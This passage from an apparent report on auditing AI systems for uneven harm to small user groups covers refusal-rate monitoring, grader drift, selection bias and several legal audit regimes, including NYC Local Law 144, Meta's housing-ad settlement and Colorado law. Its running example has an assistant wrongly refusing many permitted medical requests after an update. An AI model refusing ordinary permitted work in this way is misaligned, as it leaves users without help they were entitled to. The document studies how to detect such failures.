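The operator can grade only the conversations that take place. Feng and colleagues list several ways this can distort the monitoring of a hospital model. Patients may leave or join a hospital because of how the model performs, and doctors may consult the model only for difficult cases or for patients they think it works well for.

Suppose the small group has 1,000 members who each have ten conversations a week. After the update, the assistant wrongly refuses 44% of the requests from 200 members who rely on it for medical questions, and 4% of the requests from the other 800. The group's average is 12%. If half of the 200 stop using the assistant, the average among the remaining members falls to 8.4%. If all 200 stop, the average returns to 4%, which looks like a complete recovery on the chart.

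Weighting doesn't reliably fix this. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on the outcome as well as on who they are, both ordinary and controlled comparisons can be invalid unless the analyst knows how the selection works. Such selection occurs when users leave because of a refusal.

When users rephrase a refused request and succeed, the refusal rate understates the harm. If 12 of 100 requests are refused and all 12 users succeed on a second try, the log contains 12 refusals in 112 requests, or 10.7% instead of 12%. If the operator grades only how each conversation ended, it counts no refusals. The users still had to do extra work, and those with weaker language skills may find it harder to rephrase.

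Complaints are even less reliable. At baseline, 4% of the group's requests are refused. Suppose one in ten of those users presses the thumbs-down button, for a thumbs-down rate of 0.4%. If refusals triple but users trust the button less and only one in 30 presses it, the rate is still 0.4%. Some automatic signals fail in a similar way. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested predictive models on deliberately altered data. False positives rose for protected groups, but the inputs that seemed to matter most to the models' predictions stayed the same.

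### The main threats to each measure

When grading helpfulness, the main danger is usually that the grader's scale changes, because most answers have no correct version to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that if a grader became 0.2 points harsher towards one language on a five-point scale, scores in that language would drop about as much as if the assistant were replaced with a model a tenth of its size. Testing a grader on one subject isn't enough to rule this out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the helpfulness of financial and similar advice more consistently across languages than Llama 3.3 did (0.77 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect), but on violent and criminal subjects Haiku scored 0.42 and Llama 0.97. Tasks with checkable results avoid this problem, but a change in difficulty can still distort their scores.

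Refusals are easier to recognise, so changes in what a group asks about are probably the larger threat. The refusal rate for one topic can be many times the rate for another, and a group's interests can change within days. Indirect refusals are the next largest threat, particularly after an update that changes how the assistant phrases them.

Honesty is the hardest to grade, because the grader has to know the facts. In the joint exercise, the Cantonese annotator found the grader too confident about whether something was fictional, such as an unfamiliar poem that the model might have invented. Graders also miss some kinds of falsehood far more often than others. In a small comparison with human labels in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of overt fabrications but 46.6% of unsupported amounts, such as a bare "3.3 billion". At those rates, if unsupported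 amounts grew from 20% to 64% of the falsehoods that a group receives, the overall miss rate would rise from about 10% to 30%, the same change as in the grader update above, even though the grader stayed the same.

The unit used to count errors can also create a false gap between languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) counts invented content in tokens, the pieces a model splits text into. Words in less common languages tend to split into more tokens, which can inflate those languages' error rates. An operator comparing languages would do better to count false claims, or answers that contain at least one.

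### Anchor items, regrading and departures

Anchor items are a fixed set of conversations from each group that people have graded carefully. The operator tests every new version of the grader on them before using it. Because both versions grade the same items, a fairly small set is enough to detect a large change. If the new grader misses 30% of wrongful refusals, including all those the old one missed, about 35 known wrongful refusals from the group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

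Finding those 35 refusals takes more work, because at a refusal rate of 4% people would have to read almost 900 of the group's conversations. Reading only the conversations that the old grader marked as refusals would be quicker, but the set would then contain none of the refusals the grader missed. Borderline requests written for the purpose produce refusals faster.

Anchor items also go out of date when the assistant changes. The Japanese results suggest that a grader can recognise one model's refusals and miss another's, so the anchor set needs fresh answers after every update. Prediction-powered inference also corrects for this, because it uses a new human-graded sample from the group each time.

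Regrading means running the new grader on old conversations. In the example, it would measure a refusal rate of 2.8% for the small group in the baseline weeks as well as now, so the false improvement would disappear. A real jump to 12% would still look too small, at 5.6 points instead of 8, because the grader would miss 30% of refusals in both periods. Dividing by 0.7, the share of refusals the grader finds, restores the 8 points. For human graders, the operator can mix old conversations, with their dates removed, into each new batch and check whether the grades have shifted.

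*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses a related correction for each language:

estimated rate = share flagged × precision / recall

Recall is the share of real errors that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. This works for a single survey, but monitoring requires care, because precision changes with the error rate. Take a grader with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. At a true refusal rate of 4%, its precision is 79%, and at 12% it is 92%. An operator who kept using the old precision after the jump would estimate 10.2% instead of 12%. Inverting the formula for the measured rate avoids this, provided that m and f haven't changed:

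true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Tracking departures needs no grader. The operator lists the group's active accounts before an update, then compares their weekly conversation counts afterwards with those of accounts in other groups. In the example where 200 members leave, the group's traffic falls from 10,000 conversations a week to 8,000 while its refusal rate seems to recover. People also leave because of holidays, prices or a better competitor, so a fall in traffic is only a reason to investigate. Grading a sample of the last conversations from the accounts that stopped being used would show whether the assistant had been refusing their requests. If it had refused 44% of them, counting those users as if they had stayed would bring the group's estimated refusal rate back to 12%.

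## When to check: fixed dates, model changes or shifts in use

An operator can run checks on how a system treats different groups at fixed dates, after each change to the system, or whenever the data or the world around it shift. Most laws and court settlements tie these checks to dates or system changes, but either schedule can miss a gap between groups that changes while the system stays the same. The clearest measured example comes from property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

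### House values that stood still while prices moved

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the values that a county assessor assigns to homes. An owner's tax bill is proportional to the assigned value, so the tax is fair if the county values every home at the same fraction of its market price. But the county valued cheap homes at a higher fraction than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate. The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so each home normally keeps its assigned value for three years.

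Liu measured the unfairness as a slope. In simplified form:

log(assessed value / sale price) = a + b × log(sale price)

If assessments are fair, b is zero. In the South suburbs in 2017 it was −0.46, so doubling a home's price lowered its assessment ratio by about 27%. If the county valued a $100,000 home at its full price, it would value a $200,000 home at about $145,000.

Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the South's neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because the assessed values stayed fixed, the ratios for cheap homes fell. The slope had weakened to −0.38 by 2020, when the county next revalued these homes. At that slope, the $200,000 home in the example would be valued at about $154,000 relative to the cheaper one. The gap narrowed in this case, but it would have widened if prices had risen faster in the expensive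 neighbourhoods than in the cheap ones.

Sale price appears on both sides of the equation, so random variation in prices produces a negative slope even if the assessments are accurate. The change in slope from −0.46 to −0.38 is more trustworthy than either value alone, provided that this variation stayed about the same.

Meanwhile the county replaced its old regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and richer data. The new system reached Chicago in 2021, the North suburbs in 2022 and the South suburbs in 2023. To estimate its effect, Liu took the change in slope in areas that had the new system and subtracted the change over the same period in areas that did not. This is a difference in differences, like the formula for uneven degradation, but with slopes instead of refusal rates. It assumes that the slopes would have moved in parallel without the reform.

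In Chicago the slope was −0.43 in 2020, and the reform raised it by 0.216, removing about half of the distortion. The evidence is limited because there were only three areas to compare. Liu's preferred test gave p = 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08 in another. In the South the estimated effect was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03.

Liu gives two main reasons for the difference. Rising prices had already corrected part of the distortion in the South. The boom then stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same model's values were too low. An auditor would have found a large gain in fairness in Chicago in 2021 and none in the suburbs over the next two years.

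The system differed slightly across the three markets. In 2021 only, the county added a step that adjusted the model's predictions to stop it overvaluing cheap homes, and Liu could not isolate that step's effect. But the South's move to −0.38 doesn't depend on this comparison, because it came before the new system arrived.

An assistant's answers could also become outdated for one group. Suppose the Philippine government changes its rules on sending money home from abroad, and the assistant keeps giving the old answer. It would start to mislead many Tagalog speakers even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The surgical risk models that nobody updated also developed wider gaps in accuracy. Every house sale gives a market price to compare with the assessment, but an assistant's operator has to notice that the rules have changed and grade the answers again.

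### Audits on fixed dates

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, prohibits employers from using such a tool if more than a year has passed since the tool's last bias audit. The auditor calculates the share of people selected in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, then divides it by the share in the most selected category to get an impact ratio. Employers already report these categories to the federal government, according to DCWP (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

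Audits on fixed dates are easy to plan and enforce, since an inspector can tell from the date alone whether one is late. They also give data time to build up. In the running example, the small group supplies 2,600 graded conversations a year, so comparing one year with the next would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 4% to about 5.7%. The change detector set for a jump to 12% would usually miss a rise that small.

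New York's rule is weaker on small groups. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. The published summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate. The group in the running example supplies 1% of the data, so an auditor could leave it out of the main calculation.

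A group's share of the data is also a poor guide to how precisely an auditor can measure its selection rate. One percent of a million applicants is 10,000 people, and at a selection rate of 20% the standard error is 0.4 points. Three percent of 1,000 applicants is 30 people, and at the same selection rate the standard error is 7.3 points. The rule lets the auditor skip the group of 10,000 but not the group of 30.

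### Four-monthly reports on Meta's housing advertisements

The settlement between the US government and Meta set a tighter schedule, with reports due every four months. In 2022 the government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a system that makes the people who see each advertisement more like the people eligible to see it. It had to report to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with court oversight until June 2026.

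The main measure, which the settlement calls variance, compares two sets of shares:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of actual audience|

The shares count displays of advertisements, not people. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but the split in the actual audience is 40% to 60%, the variance is 10%. Coverage is the percentage of advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for advertisements displayed at least 300 times:

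| Measure | Coverage required | Coverage achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the four targets for advertisements displayed more than 1,000 times. An earlier review by Guidehouse found coverage of 81.3% and 58.8% on the two race measures for the last months of 2023, so the results seem to have improved. The comparison isn't exact, because in 2024 Meta also counted advertisements that had started before the reporting period.

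Meta used the sex that users reported and estimated their race from surname and area, with the proxy method described earlier. It assigned a user a race if the estimated probability of that race was above 50%, and it added random noise to protect privacy. Users whose area was unknown or had fewer than 100 adults went into an "Unknown" category, which the race measure ignores. The sex measure also ignores users who had not reported being male or female.

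Choices such as the probability threshold can matter as much as the results. Guidehouse tested the method on ten million invented users. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% increased coverage at the 10% limit by 1.9 points and cut it at the 5% limit by 1.9 points, though the added noise may explain part of both changes. By comparison, Meta had met its 10% target for race by only 1.2 points in late 2023. The noise could also be large for a single advertisement. One invented example had a variance of 3.1% in one run and 14.1% in another, with identical data.

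The variance measure is barely affected by small groups. If an advertisement never reaches a group that makes up 1% of the eligible audience, its variance rises by at most one percentage point, so the advertisement can still meet the 5% limit. The race measure also puts everyone who is not White, Hispanic or African American into a single category called "Other".

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object to the measure for other reasons. The measure counts displays, so Meta could improve its score by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few people. It could also equalise groups by showing everyone fewer advertisements. The researchers ran the same real advertisements with and without Meta's new system, and found that the system reduced variance but that the advertisements reached fewer people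 for the same money. Meta could therefore meet every target while fewer people saw housing offers.

They also doubt how much the reviewer could verify. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, which worked from totals Meta supplied and had no access to Meta's internal data. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but that mainly confirms the arithmetic. According to the government's account, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to provide any information needed for verification, and the court could settle disputes about it.

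Even on this schedule, a problem that began on May 1, 2024, would have taken six months to appear in a verified report. The reporting period ended on August 31, Meta reported on September 30, and Guidehouse reported on October 30.

### Audits after a change to the system

An audit that follows an update can examine the update as a possible cause of any decline. The operator knows the date of the update and can often still run the old version, so it can send the same requests to both versions. It can also start a betting test on the day of the update, so the test carries no losses from bets made in earlier weeks.

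Several rules require a new check when a system changes. Liu describes a settlement that requires the tenant-screening company SafeRent to have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. The EU's AI Act will require a new check against its requirements (a conformity assessment) after a high-risk system is substantially modified. It will also require a plan for collecting performance data throughout the system's life (post-market monitoring), but according to Liu, it doesn't specify which findings should trigger a review. These requirements won't apply to most general assistants, which will fall outside the high-risk category.

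Colorado's 2024 act would have used both fixed dates and system changes, requiring an impact assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The state replaced the act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

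The new act drops the impact assessment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the remaining requirements for systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. People must get notice that such a system is in use, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and human review if they ask for it. These rights help individuals, but a person whose application is rejected can't see that their group is now rejected more often than before. Two other duties would help someone check for such a change. Developers must tell the organisations using their systems about material updates, and both developers and those organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years.

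Rules of this kind depend on what counts as a substantial change, and the routine traffic adjustment that spread Claude's routing error in August 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified. Anthropic's instruction to write shorter replies lasted four days in April 2026, so an assessment due within 90 days could have begun long after the problem was over. These rules also wouldn't have required an audit in the South suburbs while the slope moved to −0.38, because the county had changed nothing.

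### Checks triggered by shifts in the data

Liu concludes that market changes, rather than fixed dates, should determine when fairness audits happen. In Cook County, how prices moved in some neighbourhoods relative to others was enough to predict which way the gap would shift, so a faster price rise in cheap neighbourhoods could have triggered a review.

For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is to track what people ask about. The small group in the running example sends 10,000 conversations a week, and a model can label the topic of each one without grading the answers. If 20% are medical, chance moves that share by about 0.4 points in a typical week, so a rise to 22% would stand out within days. The operator could then grade more of the group's medical conversations. This check needs few human graders, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed, and it misses declines that happen while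 the topics stay the same.

The operator can also monitor the results directly. The table compares three audit schedules for detecting the jump in wrongful refusals from 4% to 12%, which adds 800 refusals a week. It assumes that the jump is equally likely on any date and that every audit detects it.

| Schedule | Average wait | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit once a year | 26 weeks | about 21,000 |
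| Report every four months, verified two months later | 17 weeks | about 14,000 |
| Change detector with one false alarm a year across 20 groups | 2.4 weeks | about 1,900 |

Continuous checks can also find patterns that depend on the date. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tracks such measures as data arrive, and applies it to the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions from December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, so an auditor who looked only at a Sunday would have found almost no gap.

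This speed brings false alarms and leaves much to the judgment of FairMon's users, who choose the threshold, the time window and whether to smooth small samples towards an assumed rate. One of the paper's examples raises an alarm when a rate passes 10%. For the small group, with 50 conversations a week, that would take six or more refusals, which occur in 56% of weeks at a true rate of 12%.

Now suppose the operator smooths the rate towards 4%, giving that figure the same weight as 100 conversations. The alarm then goes off only at 12 or more refusals, which happens in only about 1.4% of weeks when the true rate is 12%. An outsider who knew only that the alarm was set at 10% could not tell these two settings apart.

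Combining the schedules seems best. A detector can catch sudden jumps, a test at each update can catch what the update broke, and an annual audit can catch slow declines and check that the operator ran the other two properly.

### What a rule for small groups would have to specify

None of the rules above appears to set the smallest decline that an audit must be able to detect. Without that figure, an operator can satisfy an audit requirement with a sample too small to reveal a decline. A rule could require, for example, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 4% to 8% within a quarter, in every listed group. Correcting for tests on 20 groups, that takes about 1,050 graded conversations per period. The small group supplies 650 a quarter, so the operator would have to grade 400 more. Groups with too little traffic would need a longer period or test requests written by their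 members.

The rule would also have to specify how to report an inconclusive result. If it sets 8% as the highest acceptable rate, an audit can have three outcomes, depending on whether the 95% interval is entirely below 8%, entirely above it or includes it. The table uses Wilson intervals.

| Graded conversations | Wrongful refusals | 95% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% | Inconclusive |
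| 50 | 6 | 5.6% to 23.8% | Inconclusive |
| 500 | 20 | 2.6% to 6.1% | Within the limit |
| 500 | 60 | 9.4% to 15.1% | Above the limit |

With 50 conversations, the audit finds "no significant breach of the limit" both in a typical week before the jump and in a typical week after it. That finding is correct, but on its own it hides the fact that the audit could not have shown that the group was within the limit in either week. The published result should therefore include the interval and the number of conversations.

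If an inconclusive result counts as a pass, operators have a reason to grade less, and if it counts as a failure, they have a reason to stop recording small groups at all. A sensible middle course is to require more grading by a set date after an inconclusive result. With 500 conversations, a group whose true rate is still 4% would fall within the limit about 97% of the time.

An audit also needs a rule for missing data, and Guidehouse's method is a good model. Guidehouse counted every advertisement with serious data gaps as a failure, then recalculated coverage. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target, so the gaps could not have changed the verdict. The same calculation would often change the verdict for a small group, and the audit should then report the result as inconclusive.

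Finally, someone has to act on an alarm. New York's law requires no specific action after a bad audit, according to DCWP's guidance, although other discrimination laws still apply. Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's new act, but until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. A rule for an assistant could specify who must order the confirmation sample and by when, and give someone the authority to restore the previous version.

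With the combined procedure described earlier, false warnings are common but false confirmations are rare, so it makes sense to immediately report only confirmed declines to outside bodies. The operator should still log every warning, along with the reason for closing it, and fix its thresholds before each period so that it can't raise them after an alarm. An outside reviewer could then read the log at the annual audit.

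Even after a decline is confirmed, someone still has to judge whether the update is worthwhile, because it may also have brought benefits. Anthropic, for example, accepted slightly worse results from Claude Code in return for faster responses. When such a trade makes results worse mainly for 1% of users, the people responsible for launching the update are poorly placed to make that judgement alone.
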